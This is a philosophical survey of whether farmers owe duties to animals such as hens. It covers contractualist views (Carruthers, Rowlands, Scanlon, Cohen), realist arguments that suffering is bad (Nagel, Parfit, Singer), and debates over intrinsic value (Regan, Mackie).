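
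This resembles Kant's view of the man who shoots his old dog, except that Carruthers thinks the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people is cultural. Western parents treat pets as family and teach children not to pull out the cat's whiskers, so attitudes to animal and human suffering develop together. Where people don't keep pets or use animals in moral education, he expects the two attitudes to be independent. He thinks someone in such a culture who slowly strangles a dog, perhaps believing that this improves the meat, is not being cruel, although a Westerner doing the same would be. Carruthers concludes that Western attitudes to animals belong to the conventional part of morality, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

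His evidence for the link within Western culture is his own observation and a remark by an officer of Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. He infers that other cultures separate feelings about animals from feelings about people, but he does not document it. If he is right, a society could make cruelty to hens innocent by teaching children to keep their feelings about hens apart from their feelings about people, and many Westerners already love dogs while giving little thought to hens.

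Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), accepts Carruthers's arguments for the sake of discussion and claims that they lead much further than Carruthers wanted. Carruthers had defended workers on factory farms by saying that they act from a serious motive, earning a living. Boonin-Vail replies that the choice is usually between one job and another, and that the contractors could prefer an economy that offered other jobs. The customer's motive is weaker still, since someone who buys meat lasagne instead of vegetable lasagne is not choosing between eating and going hungry. Even if she couldn't bear to hurt the animal herself, paying someone else to do it shows the same indifference, much as a man too squeamish to murder his wife is no better for hiring a killer.

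Boonin-Vail also attacks the difference in status between infants and animals. Carruthers denies that his arguments show only that it is convenient to treat infants *as if* they had moral status. He says a contractualist can't separate that from really having it, because the true moral principles are simply the ones rational agents would choose. But he also thinks that contractors would want people to care about animals for the animals' own sake. Boonin-Vail argues that, by the same reasoning, animals have moral status too. If Carruthers calls the animals' status a useful illusion, he says, then the infants' status is one too, since it also rests on benefits to rational agents.

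Carruthers could reply that the contractors give infants rights but only encourage a *feeling* towards animals, which people can have without anyone granting animals a right. Even so, Boonin-Vail has shown that an indirect justification doesn't rule out direct status, since otherwise infants would have no direct status either.

### Hiding the species

Tom Regan argued in 1983 that Rawls's veil should also hide the choosers' species. If they don't know their sex, class or character, he saw no good reason why they should know their species. A chooser who might turn out to be a hen would want rules that protect hens.

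Carruthers replies that the veil hides features that nearly everyone agrees are morally irrelevant, but people disagree about whether species is one of them. He also thinks Regan's change would spoil the theory. If rational agents construct moral rules so that they can live together, it is clear where morality comes from and why they should care about it. Both become unclear if the rules must suit beings that could not take part. Regan's proposal also can't be carried over to Scanlon's version, in which people know who they are.

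Rowlands answers the point about agreement by looking at how Rawls argued. Most people already believed that nobody deserves to be born rich, and that it is unfair for such luck to decide how well a life goes. Rawls noticed that nobody deserves to be born talented either, although most people thought talent entitled its owner to more. He used a principle people accepted to correct their beliefs about where it applied. As Rowlands states the principle, people who are not responsible for having a property are not morally entitled to it, and so are not entitled to the benefits it brings. Nobody earns rationality or membership of the human species. The veil must therefore hide both, and moral protection can't be a privilege of those who happen to have them.

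Rowlands adds that the choosers' own rationality is no reason for them to protect only rational beings. They must be able to reason to choose rules, but they can choose rules that also protect beings that cannot reason. They also know that they were once infants and that they may lose their reason through an accident or old age. Carruthers had rejected the point about losing one's reason. He doubted that someone left with severe dementia would still be the same person, and noted that some people hope someone will kill them if they reach that state.

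The principle about unearned properties seems too strong. Good eyesight is unearned, but it is still relevant to who may drive a lorry. Sentience is also unearned, so the veil would have to hide it, and the chooser might turn out to be a rock. Rowlands accepts this but says it does no harm, because nothing matters to a rock. A chooser therefore has no reason to worry about becoming one, and the rules end up protecting only sentient beings.

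### A choice with numbers

Suppose a society has equal numbers of people and hens, and someone behind the veil must decide whether to allow cages. The invented figures below measure how good each life is on a single scale, where zero is neither good nor bad. People lose 2 points under a ban because eggs cost more.

| | Cages allowed | Cages banned |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a person | 60 | 58 |
| Life as a hen | −20 | 5 |

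A selfish chooser who knows that she is human allows cages, because her life is worth 60 with them and 58 under a ban. If she doesn't know her species and treats every life as equally likely to be hers, cages give her an average of (60 − 20) ÷ 2 = 20, and a ban gives her (58 + 5) ÷ 2 = 31.5. She would still choose the ban if people outnumbered hens by less than 12.5 to one. At that ratio, the loss of 2 to each person cancels out the gain of 25 to each hen. If she looks only at the worst life she might have, as Rawls's principle about wealth suggests, she bans cages however few hens there are, because the worst life is −20 with cages and 5 under a ban.

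The result depends on the hen's figures, which nobody knows how to measure on the same scale as the price of eggs. If a cage made a hen's life worse by only 1, allowing cages would give the higher average, though a chooser who looked only at the worst life would still ban them. Rowlands points out that the chooser only has to suppose that she is a hen and ask what rules would suit a hen's preferences, as a man can ask what rules he would want if he were a woman. She doesn't have to imagine what it is like to be a hen. This helps her work out what hens want, but not how much their wants matter compared with people's.

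One might also object that nobody could have been a hen. Rowlands replies that he couldn't have been a woman, or a man with different parents, either. The veil is a way of reasoning fairly, so it doesn't have to describe something that could happen.

The number of hens raises another problem. Suppose a third option ends egg farming and leaves people at 57. Farmers would breed no hens, so every life would be human and the average would rise to 57. The chooser would prefer this to the ban on cages, even though the hens' lives under that ban were worth living. Rowlands favours a vegetarian world over one in which farmed animals live well, because those animals would still lose their lives for human pleasure. But most of them would never have lived in a vegetarian world, and the veil doesn't settle how to compare a short, pleasant life with no life at all.

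Giving the hen a row in the table is also an assumption. If Carruthers removes that row, the chooser allows cages, and arithmetic cannot show that removing it was wrong.

### Trustees and people who care

Scanlon's test has no veil of ignorance, so it can include animals only if someone speaks for them. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore, 2021) reports that Scanlon thinks we can wrong only beings to whom it makes sense to justify ourselves. These beings have attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, that we can ask them to give reasons for. He allows that trustees could reject principles on behalf of animals, and that someone who tortures an animal may seem to have reason to feel guilty *towards* it. But he prefers to say that inflicting pain without justification is wrong because pain is bad, and that it does not wrong the animal itself. He thinks trustees would object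 only to pain, so appointing them would make little practical difference.

Scanlon does accept trustees for humans who will never be able to reason, because they were born to human beings. He denies that this is speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Elmore and the philosopher Matthew Talbert disagree. In *Contractualism and our duties to nonhuman animals*, Talbert (2006) argues that Scanlon's theory can include duties to animals with little change, and that if it can't, there are reasons to doubt the theory that go beyond animals.

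According to Elmore, one of Talbert's main points is that Scanlon asks which principles people could reasonably reject if they were thoughtful enough, not which ones they actually reject. In effect, Scanlon makes each adult her own idealised trustee. If a theorist already has to work out what an ordinary person's interests would give her reason to reject, he can do the same for a hen. Scanlon could reply that an adult could at least understand the justification, which a hen never could. But some of the humans for whom he accepts trustees could never understand it either.

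Elmore thinks trustees are a roundabout way of explaining most duties to animals. Someone who kicks a dog he has lived with for years causes it pain and also betrays a relationship in which the dog has come to trust him. Scanlon suggests that remorse can show us whom we have wronged, and Elmore says he feels such remorse after shouting at his own dog. To extend the duty beyond pets, he uses Scanlon's example of a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney to save you. Such a friend values you only because he happens to like you. People who cherish dogs but eat pigs value their dogs in much the same way, since pigs have similar capacities for relationships.

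Elmore attributes some people's lack of remorse about animals to cultural bias, but Carruthers could just as easily say that culture explains why others feel remorse. Elmore's account also supports duties to dogs more securely than duties to hens, because it rests mainly on the capacity for relationships, though he thinks sentience alone may be enough.

Another approach relies on the contractors' own concern for animals. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, works with contracts for mutual advantage, like Gauthier's. He distinguishes the primary moral status of beings that can agree to restrain themselves from the secondary status they can confer on others. If enough contractors care about animals, they can insist on rules under which people owe animals direct consideration. The people who make a rule need not be the ones it protects, as when adults vote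 for laws that give children rights.

Cohen expects the contractors to favour humans when interests conflict, and to leave some animals out altogether. His example is the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes. People might owe it nothing directly and still agree not to destroy it needlessly. In a later article, *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016), Cohen argues that many animals can have enough moral status to require decent treatment, even if their status is not equal to that of humans.

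On this view, a hen can have a real claim on the farmer, but Regan's objection to crude contractarianism still applies, because the claim lapses if too few people care. Carruthers would exclude such concerns from Scanlon's test. He argues that if animal lovers may reject a rule because they care about animals, then others may reject rules that let people dress, make love or worship as they please. A bargain like Cohen's can weigh all these concerns against each other, but the result may not be fair to hens or to unpopular people.

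### The belief that goes in first

A contract seems to include animals only if someone already believes that they matter. Carruthers makes this objection to appointing trustees for animals. Nobody would appoint one for hens without thinking that hens deserve protection, so morality would become the rules chosen by people who already believed that animals have moral status. He adds that mountains and old buildings could have trustees too. This is less worrying, because nothing can go well or badly from a building's point of view, but the objection that the argument is circular remains. It also applies to Rowlands, since his principle about unearned advantages is a moral belief. Cohen's contractors need only care about animals, but if they care because they think cruelty is wrong, they too already believe that animals matter.

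Rawls's design has the same feature. Riquelme Peña (2024), in *Constructivismo, contractualismo y teoría política animal*, notes that Rawls builds in the moral ideas that persons are free and equal and that society is a fair system of cooperation. Rawls also adjusted his description of the veil until it gave principles that matched his considered judgments, while revising some of those judgments to fit the principles. Carruthers concedes that a theorist relies on moral beliefs when deciding what the veil should hide. He thinks Scanlon's version avoids this, because women would veto a rule that favoured men, so no theorist has to declare sex irrelevant. But someone still has to decide who gets a veto. Scanlon's test gives one to Hume's rational but helpless creatures, which self-interest alone would not do.

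Carruthers also suggests, in *Contractualism and Animals*, that humans evolved an innate idea of morality as rules that others could freely accept, and a desire to justify themselves by such rules. If that is what morality is for human beings, there is no other moral standpoint from which to object that it leaves animals out. Rowlands replies that how morality began doesn't determine what it now covers. Moral feelings may have evolved because they helped genes survive, but it doesn't follow that morality protects only genes.

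Carruthers can say that he is describing the idea of morality itself, not merely its origin. But then his description should fit how people think, and he admits that most people believe cruelty is wrong because of what happens to the animal. He has to explain that belief away, but it is at least as reasonable to take it as evidence that the human idea of morality was never purely contractual.

If the contract has to start from moral beliefs, it may seem unnecessary. In *Much Ado About Nothing*, the political theorist Robert Garner (2012) sees some use in a contractual case for animals, since adding it to the well-known cases from rights and utility would cover "all the bases". But in other work, which Riquelme Peña quotes, he argues that defenders of animals could appeal directly to the principle about unearned advantages and leave out the contract. Riquelme Peña replies that a theory can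 start from some moral ideas and construct others from them, and that imagining a contract helps keep irrelevant influences out of the reasoning.

This is a fair defence of the contract as a way of thinking, but it gives up the claim that the contract creates duties to animals, as Rowlands openly acknowledges. In his version, the contract helps people discover what is right but doesn't determine it. We therefore can't use his veil to settle whether the duty to the hen is a fact or a convention, because we can ask the same question about the principle he used to design it.

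### The code that serves a society best

According to the philosopher David Copp's society-centred theory, moral truth depends on which moral code would best serve a society's needs if its members lived by it. The theory doesn't require any agreement, actual or hypothetical. A whole society could still be mistaken about which code would serve it best, as it could about the terms of a hypothetical agreement.

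Like the contract theories, Copp's (2012) theory in *Animals, Fundamental Moral Standing, and Speciesism* starts from human beings. It takes morality to be fundamentally concerned with advancing human welfare by enabling people to live together successfully. Copp nevertheless argues that people have direct duties to animals, based on the animals' own fundamental moral status. He admits that the two claims are in tension but thinks they are compatible.

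Both can be true because a code's rules need not mention its purpose. A school might require teachers to give every accused pupil a fair hearing because this keeps the school orderly, but the teacher still owes the hearing to the pupil. In the same way, the code that best served human beings could include a rule against making any sentient being suffer without good reason, and a farmer would owe it to the hen to follow that rule. Carruthers starts from a similar idea of what morality is for. He concludes that animals have no moral status because kindness to them is justified by its benefits to people, but this doesn't follow if Copp is right.

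Whether the best code would include such a rule depends on what people and societies are like. Copp discusses the psychological limits of human concern and the values that societies hold, and either could favor protecting the hen. If people find it hard to learn compassion that stops at their own species, a code that extends compassion to animals may serve them better. A society that already values the welfare of animals has a further reason to protect them. But if the members of another society could be kind to each other while caring nothing for hens, its best code might leave hens out. The duty to the hen would then be a fact in the first society, even if everyone there denied it, but might not exist in the second.

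## Is the badness of suffering a fact that gives everyone a reason?

If farmers owe hens something only where the code that best serves their society protects hens, then some farmers may owe them nothing, although their hens suffer as much as any others. Moral realists think a hen's suffering gives every farmer a reason to prevent it, because of what suffering is like. Their main argument has four steps:

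1. Agony is bad for the one who is in it.
2. It is also simply bad, whoever is in it.
3. So anyone who could prevent it has a reason to do so.
4. So people owe it to animals not to cause it.

Each step claims more than the one before, and many philosophers who accept the early ones reject the later ones.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

Almost everyone accepts that agony is bad for the one who is in it, but philosophers disagree about why. Subjectivists, following Hume, think that all of a person's reasons come from what she wants. For example, she has a reason to go to a shop that sells oranges only if she wants oranges. On this view, agony is bad for people because they want it to stop. Realists think this explanation is backwards. In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that people in pain want it to stop because it is bad.

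The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended the realist view by imagining a man with "Future Tuesday Indifference". As Parfit (1995) explained in an interview, this man cares equally about his whole future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He knows all the facts, including that the agony will be his and that he will hate it when it comes. If his reasons come only from what he wants now, he has no reason to choose the mild pain. Parfit thought this conclusion was plainly false. He compared the man with ordinary people who put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse.

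Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) uses cases like this to build a general argument against subjectivism. As Sobel (2011) presents it in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, we have reasons now to avoid future agony, subjectivism can't account for them, and so subjectivism is false. Sobel accepts that we have these reasons but still defends subjectivism. A subjectivist could, for example, count what the man will want on Tuesday as well as what he wants today. That gives the right answer, but a realist can ask why a desire the man doesn't yet have should matter to him now, unless it's because the agony will be bad.

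A hen presumably has no attitude to next Tuesday, but a hen in pain wants the pain to stop, so both sides can agree that pain is bad for it. *Pain's Evils* describes a similar dispute about whether pain is bad because we dislike the sensation or because it is unpleasant, and compares the two camps to the blind men who each felt a different part of an elephant. Either account could apply to a hen, and neither makes the badness of its pain depend on what the farmer thinks.

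### The man in the next bed

Someone can accept that each of us has a reason to avoid our own pain but deny that anyone else's pain gives us a reason to do anything. Nagel calls a value "agent-relative" if it gives a reason only to the person concerned, and "agent-neutral" if it gives one to everyone. He thinks the badness of pain is at least partly agent-neutral. If it were only agent-relative, a woman with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but from an outside point of view there would be no reason for her to have one.

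Nagel imagines people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why the man groaning in the next bed has a reason to want one too. But he asks how the other man's pain could give *him* a reason to want that man treated. Nagel calls the question crazy. He answers that the other man's pain is "just as awful as yours", and that this is the reason to want it treated.

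Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, adds that the thought "this is mine" plays no part in how bad a pain seems to the person who has it, at least at the most basic level. The sufferer objects to the experience itself, so someone looking on can share the same attitude: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." If Nagel is right, a hen needs no concept of itself for its pain to be bad, because the badness of pain doesn't depend on such a concept even in humans.

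Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that each person's pain could be equally awful without being bad for everyone. Every child may be equally precious to its own parents, for example, but it doesn't follow that every child is precious to all parents. Carlson argues that Nagel needs a further reason to think the awfulness of pain is agent-neutral, and that he doesn't give one.

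Nagel partly concedes this. He admits that he finds the claim self-evident, so it is hard to support with anything more certain, and that people can deny it without contradicting themselves. His argument is about the burden of proof. Anyone who takes up an outside point of view has to take some view of pain, and everyone with a burn wants to be rid of the pain without being taught to want this. The natural conclusion is that the pain is bad. To resist it, he says, we would need a far-fetched story in which pain serves some cosmic good, or a proof that no value is agent-neutral. But Carlson can agree that burns are terrible for everyone who has them and still not see why the burden of proof is his. The argument will persuade people who are more certain that the pain of the man in the next bed gives them a reason to act than they are of any theory of reasons.

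The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar conclusion by comparing individuals. His axiom, quoted in the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Mapping morality* (2022), is that no individual's good is more important than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Sidgwick thought that people who reflected on this carefully would find it self-evident.

The axiom only makes a comparison, so it would be true even if nobody's good mattered. Sidgwick therefore added that a rational being must aim at good in general and not just at some part of it. To apply this to hens, he also needed to show that hens have a good. He identified ultimate good with happiness, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick, 1907) he thought it arbitrary to count only the happiness of humans and not that of every being that can feel pleasure and pain.

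Other philosophers deny that all suffering is bad. Many who believe in retribution think that a murderer's suffering isn't bad, because he deserves it. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Parfit thought it was objectively true that "no one could ever deserve to suffer". This dispute doesn't affect whether a hen's suffering is bad, since nobody seriously thinks that hens deserve to suffer.

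### Badness as a feeling

Neither Nagel nor Parfit thought that science could discover the badness of pain, but some naturalists think that we discover it whenever we are in pain. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that badness is a felt quality of certain experiences. In her view, we get the idea of badness by feeling it, much as we get the idea of redness by seeing red. When we call a pain bad in itself, we are describing how it feels.

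In *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, because people disagree so widely about morality. But he considers introspection a reliable guide to what our experiences are like. He thinks we can learn by introspection that pleasure is good, in the same way we learn that an experience of lemon yellow is bright. He concludes that pleasure is the only good, because we have no other reliable source of moral knowledge.

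*Bad by Nature* also says that badness is part of what pain is, but it treats pains as bodily episodes that need not be conscious. On that view, a pain could be bad even if nobody felt it. Rawlette and Sinhababu tie badness to experience, so on their view a hen's pain is bad only if the hen feels it.

In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Peter Singer objects to the general strategy on Hume's ground that no description entails an "ought". But he thinks that when we reflect on what suffering is like, we can see that it is good to prevent it, which is close to the naturalists' view. He counts this as non-naturalism because the moral claim is a further step, though he admits that the difference is small. He also notes that Parfit and Peter Railton, a leading naturalist, found their views converging.

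The two kinds of realist face different difficulties. For Nagel, the badness of pain just *is* the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want it to stop. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, similarly writes of things going worse in an "impartial-reason-implying sense". If pain is bad in this sense, everyone has a reason to want it to stop, but Carlson doubts that Nagel and Parfit can show that it is. Naturalists can more easily show that a hen's pain is bad, because they use "bad" for a quality that the pain has. They then have to explain why the hen's pain gives a reason to a farmer who doesn't feel it.

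### Singer and the amoralist

Singer argued for better treatment of animals for decades without believing that their suffering gave everyone a reason to act. At Oxford he adopted his teacher R. M. Hare's view that moral judgments are prescriptions, somewhat like commands, and that a speaker must be willing to apply them whichever position she is in.

Singer's best-known argument about animals didn't need moral facts. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), he explains that most people reject giving extra weight to the interests of their own race or sex, but give it to those of their own species. Some defend this by pointing to human rationality, yet they also rank humans who will never be rational above every animal. Singer presses them to make their beliefs consistent. He acknowledges that they could do so by deciding that racism and sexism are not wrong, so the argument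 works only on people who won't give up that premise. In High Profiles' *Live and Let Die?* (2002), he nevertheless said that argument can show some ethical positions to be indefensible, and that to that extent he was not a relativist.

Singer worried about the amoralist, someone who declines to make moral judgments. Hare derived the demand for impartiality from the meaning of moral words, so a person could escape the demand by not using those words. Singer told the Institute of Art and Ideas that such a person would seem to have no reason, apart from self-interest, to avoid "gratuitously punching someone in the face". He tried for years to avoid this conclusion within Hare's framework and eventually decided he couldn't.

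Around that time he read a draft of *On What Matters*, which persuaded him that objectivism was a workable alternative. He had long doubted that there could be truths outside the natural world, but he came to think that logic and mathematics might also consist of such truths. He told the Future of Life Institute that he thinks of moral truths as truths that any sufficiently rational being could grasp, including one from another galaxy, and not as objects floating in space. He calls this view plausible rather than certain and admits that it is somewhat mysterious. On his view, if some animals can feel pain but can't judge anything good or bad, the universe is still better if they suffer less.

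Colom Nicolau (2026), in *Els fonaments metaètics del primer Peter Singer*, describes a second stage in Singer's thought, influenced by Parfit and Sidgwick. His theory of value changed along with his view of moral truth. On Hare's account, nothing could be good in itself, so Singer had aimed to satisfy as many of the preferences of people and animals as possible. Once he accepted objective values, he could ask whether happiness was good even when nobody preferred it. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, recalls that discussions with his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek persuaded him that the best form of utilitarianism aims at happiness. He links this change to his new view of moral truth, although he told the Future of Life Institute that he could have become an objectivist and kept his old theory of value.

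Singer's main practical conclusion stayed the same. He condemned factory farming in *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and in Conversations with Tyler (2023) he called the suffering it causes "indefensible". In the 2025 foreword he still lists it among the issues that matter most to him.

The change makes more difference to the ethics of killing. On a theory based on preferences, killing an animal can be wrong because it frustrates the animal's desire to go on living. On a theory based on happiness, the objection has to be that the animal and others lose happiness, and a critic can reply that a new, equally happy animal could make up the loss. Singer tried to combine the two theories in 2011, and in the foreword he credits the philosopher Jeff McMahan with showing the difficulties this caused on the subject of killing. But both theories count against keeping a hen for life in a cage that makes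 it miserable and that it wants to leave.

Singer could keep his conclusions about farming after the change because most of his readers already thought that cruelty was wrong, and he could appeal to that belief. He needed objectivism for the few amoralists who didn't share it.

### A reason that moves nobody

Telling an amoralist that he has a reason not to hurt animals may not change what he does. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that in such a case the claim would also be false. In an interview with Walker in *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer explains that on Williams's view all reasons are internal, meaning that they depend on a person's own projects. Someone who wants to surf big waves has a reason to practise on small ones, but this desire gives no reason to people who don't want to surf. Singer thinks we all have an external reason, one that doesn't depend on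 our projects, to reduce suffering, including that of strangers and animals.

Williams accepted that people can be wrong about their reasons. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix petrol with tonic because he thinks the petrol is gin. He believes he has a reason to drink the mixture, though he has none. But the farmer who knows exactly what his cage does to the hen, and is unmoved, has made no such mistake. If we tell him that the hen's pain gives him a reason, we don't seem to give him anything he could use in deciding what to do.

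A realist can reply that a consideration can count in favour of an act even if it doesn't move a particular person. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays also knows the facts and remains unmoved. If he still has a reason to avoid next Tuesday's agony, then being unmoved doesn't show that a person lacks a reason. But the man will want the agony to stop when Tuesday comes, so a subjectivist can trace his reason to that later desire. The farmer will never feel the hen's pain. The comparison therefore helps the realist only if the agony itself gives the man his reason, which the subjectivist denies.

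Realists also don't claim that recognising a reason guarantees acting on it. Singer imagines aliens who see the case for giving human interests equal weight but like the taste of human flesh so much that they eat people anyway. Most of us can easily believe that the aliens would be ignoring a good reason. In a 2011 column about Parfit in the Taipei Times, Singer adds that reasons to prevent other people's agony are not always conclusive, so someone may recognise one and still have a better reason to do something else.

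Parfit was baffled that Williams couldn't see that there were external reasons. Singer thinks this upset Parfit so much because deep disagreement among thoughtful people casts doubt on whether there are any truths to see. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) goes further and says we should suspend judgment when equally capable philosophers disagree with us, even if our own view still seems true.

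Yet Crisp also thinks that no reasonable person could deny that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce the most happiness. Suppose two cages cost the same and differ only in that one hurts the hen. Choosing that one would waste something of value for nothing. This is a good test because it removes all the usual excuses. But a follower of Williams could still say that a farmer who cares nothing for hens has no reason to prefer either cage. If that follower is as capable as Crisp, Crisp should, by his own standard, suspend judgment here too.

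### A bad event and a wronged hen

Better cages usually cost more, so the farmer also needs to know how strong his reason is. In the earlier example, a larger cage meant a loss of 4 for him and spared the hen a loss of 20. If the hen's loss gives him a reason, he should buy the cage unless he is allowed to count his own losses more than five times as heavily as hers.

Sidgwick couldn't prove that this would be irrational. He thought that reason supports the general good but also seems to support a person's own good, and that it doesn't settle which to follow when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve this conflict by arguing that evolution explains away the egoist's conviction. According to Singer, Parfit thought it might be rational to refuse a significant harm to oneself when a stranger would gain only slightly more, but a ratio of five to one is well beyond that.

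Even if the badness of a hen's suffering gives the farmer a strong reason to prevent it, he may not owe that to the hen. He seems to wrong a hen if he breaks its leg with a kick, but nobody wrongs a hen that breaks its leg in a storm. If the two hens suffer equally, anyone who could have prevented either injury had a reason to, so the badness of their pain can't explain why only the first seems to be wronged. Suppose instead that the farmer can stop a neighbour from caging two hens only by caging one of his own. He should do it if the badness of suffering is all that matters, but if he owes his own hen decent treatment, the benefit to the other two may not justify caging it.

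In *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), Korsgaard argues against Nagel that values arise between people and rest on their relations with each other. If I hurt you, your complaint against me is more than that something bad has happened. Her view fits the idea of owing something *to* someone much better than Nagel's does, but it is harder to extend to a hen, which can't exchange reasons with anybody. Korsgaard needed a separate argument for animals, which she based on what valuing anything involves.

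Utilitarians can accept the gap and deny that it matters. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked Singer on Conversations with Tyler whether utilitarianism was a theory of obligation as well as of good outcomes, Singer replied that we are obliged to maximise utility, though people who are likely to miscalculate may do better by following rules. On this view, the farmer's kick is wrong because it does more harm than good, and he has no more reason to avoid causing suffering than to prevent it.

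Other realists appeal to more than the badness of pain. Nagel himself thought that ethics couldn't rest only on agent-neutral values. In his later book *Mind and Cosmos*, he includes among the truths about value that if a person's act will make another creature suffer, this "counts against doing it". That applies to the kick and not to the storm, but it doesn't follow that the reason is owed to the creature. A realist could go further and hold that causing a sentient being pain without good reason wrongs that being. If there can be facts about what people have reason to do, it is hard to see why there couldn't also be facts about who has a claim on them.

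Such a claim needs its own support, however, because suffering could be bad even if nobody owed anybody anything. Crisp takes seriously the Buddhist idea that there are no lasting selves, only moments of consciousness, and he suspects that talk of events might then replace talk of actions and reasons. The world could still be better with less suffering, but a farmer could not owe a hen a larger cage, because neither would exist as a lasting self.

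## Why is intrinsic value a disputed ground for duties to animals?

A farmer may have a reason to prevent a hen's pain because the pain is bad, but that doesn't explain why he would owe it to the hen to do so. Many defenders of animals answer that the hen has intrinsic value, so people may not treat it as a mere tool. Philosophers use "intrinsic value" in several senses, and an argument for a hen's value in one sense may not support its value in another.

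The standard sense of "intrinsic value" comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore. A thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so the thing would be just as good if nothing else existed. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagined a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anybody would ever see. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. A hen's pleasure in a dust bath is a less contentious example. It seems good because of how it feels, regardless of what it leads to or whether anybody knows of it.

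According to Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), Moore thought that any intrinsic value must be objective, but that a value could be objective without being intrinsic. Suppose "better" meant "better able to survive". It would be a matter of fact which of two breeds of hen was better, but it would depend on the weather and the foxes as well as on the hens.

Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that philosophers had confused two distinctions. One is whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means, and the other is whether it has its value in itself or gets it from another source. A thing with final value is good as an end, wherever that value comes from. In Korsgaard's example, someone may want a mink coat for its own sake and refuse to swap it for a warmer plastic parka, but nobody would care about coats at all if people didn't feel the cold.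 Shelly Kagan gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which might be worth keeping for its own sake, but only because of its history.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that these things can't have final value. The pen matters because it helped to free enslaved people, so its value depends on the value of something else, and the main accounts of final value all rule out that kind of dependence. Tucker calls the pen's value sentimental. If he is right, a dog that matters only because it belonged to somebody's late husband also has sentimental value, and somebody's affection for a hen isn't enough to give the hen final value.

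Langton adds that a thing can have value without anyone valuing it, and that people can value a thing that has no value. Penicillin was valuable for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do, while a child may treasure a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even though it has no value. So we can't settle whether hens have value in themselves by pointing out that egg producers value them as a means, or that some people love them.

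### Regan's cup

Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) contains the best-known argument that animals have rights because of their value. Regan used "intrinsic value" for the value of experiences and "inherent value" for the value of individuals.

Tom Regan thought utilitarians treated individuals as mere receptacles. Rowlands explains this with the image of a cup. For a utilitarian, the pleasures or satisfied desires in the cup are valuable, but the cup is not, so an equally happy replacement could make up for a hen that a farmer kills painlessly. Rowlands also imagines several hundred million people who enjoy watching a few hundred friendless captives fight to the death. If the spectators' pleasure outweighs the captives' misery, the games produce the better utilitarian total, though most people would think them unjust.

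Regan also rejected the view that justice gives more to people with greater talents or virtues, because it could justify slavery and caste. He concluded that individuals themselves must have value, apart from their experiences. Nobody earns this inherent value or loses it through wrongdoing, and it doesn't depend on being useful or loved, so everyone who has it has it equally. It also can't be measured on the same scale as the value of experiences, so the pleasure of spectators at the games can't outweigh a captive's inherent value, however many spectators there are.

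Regan attributed inherent value to every "subject-of-a-life", meaning an individual with beliefs, desires, perception, memory, emotions and a sense of its own future. It can act to get what it wants, it remains the same individual over time, and its life can go well or badly for it. Regan chose this criterion because it covers both responsible adults and those who can't be responsible for what they do, such as young children and many animals.

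Pigs clearly qualify as subjects-of-a-life. Hens are less certain, because Regan limited his official case to mammals to avoid disputes about other animals' minds, though he thought birds were likely to qualify. A sense of its own future may be the hardest item on the list to establish in a hen. Rowlands thinks Regan required every item, and suggests most of them should be enough. Regan said only that being a subject-of-a-life was sufficient for inherent value, so a hen that failed the test might still have inherent value.

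Regan then moved from value to rights. His respect principle requires people to treat individuals with inherent value in ways that respect that value, which rules out harming one merely to produce the best overall outcome. Each subject-of-a-life has a welfare, and harming such an individual normally fails to respect its value. His harm principle therefore gives people a duty not to harm it unless something overrides that duty. Regan understood a right as a valid claim to some kind of treatment, which a correct moral principle must support. The respect and harm principles support such a claim for a pig, so the pig has a right. A farmer can't answer that better treatment would cost him money, because Regan thought that farming animals as a renewable resource already denied them respect.

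Regan started with moral beliefs that people hold after reflection, such as the belief that the games are unjust, and argued that inherent value explains them better than any rival does. Physicists reason similarly when they infer particles from tracks in a cloud chamber. Regan's argument therefore doesn't derive value from a description of animals' minds, though it may look as if it does.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

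Regan believed that a veal calf has inherent value even if nobody cares about it, and that everyone must respect that value whatever they want. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that anything could have value that binds people regardless of their desires. Philosophy A Level, a study site, quotes his claim that objective values would be "entities or qualities or relations of a very strange sort", which people could detect only through a special faculty.

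*The Argument from Queerness* explains that Mackie's argument combines several arguments. One concerns what values would be. We can measure a hen's stress hormones and the size of her cage, but neither measurement would reveal an instruction to open the cage. Another concerns how we could know of such an instruction. A third concerns how moral facts are connected to ordinary ones. People say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and Mackie asked what in the world this "because" refers to.

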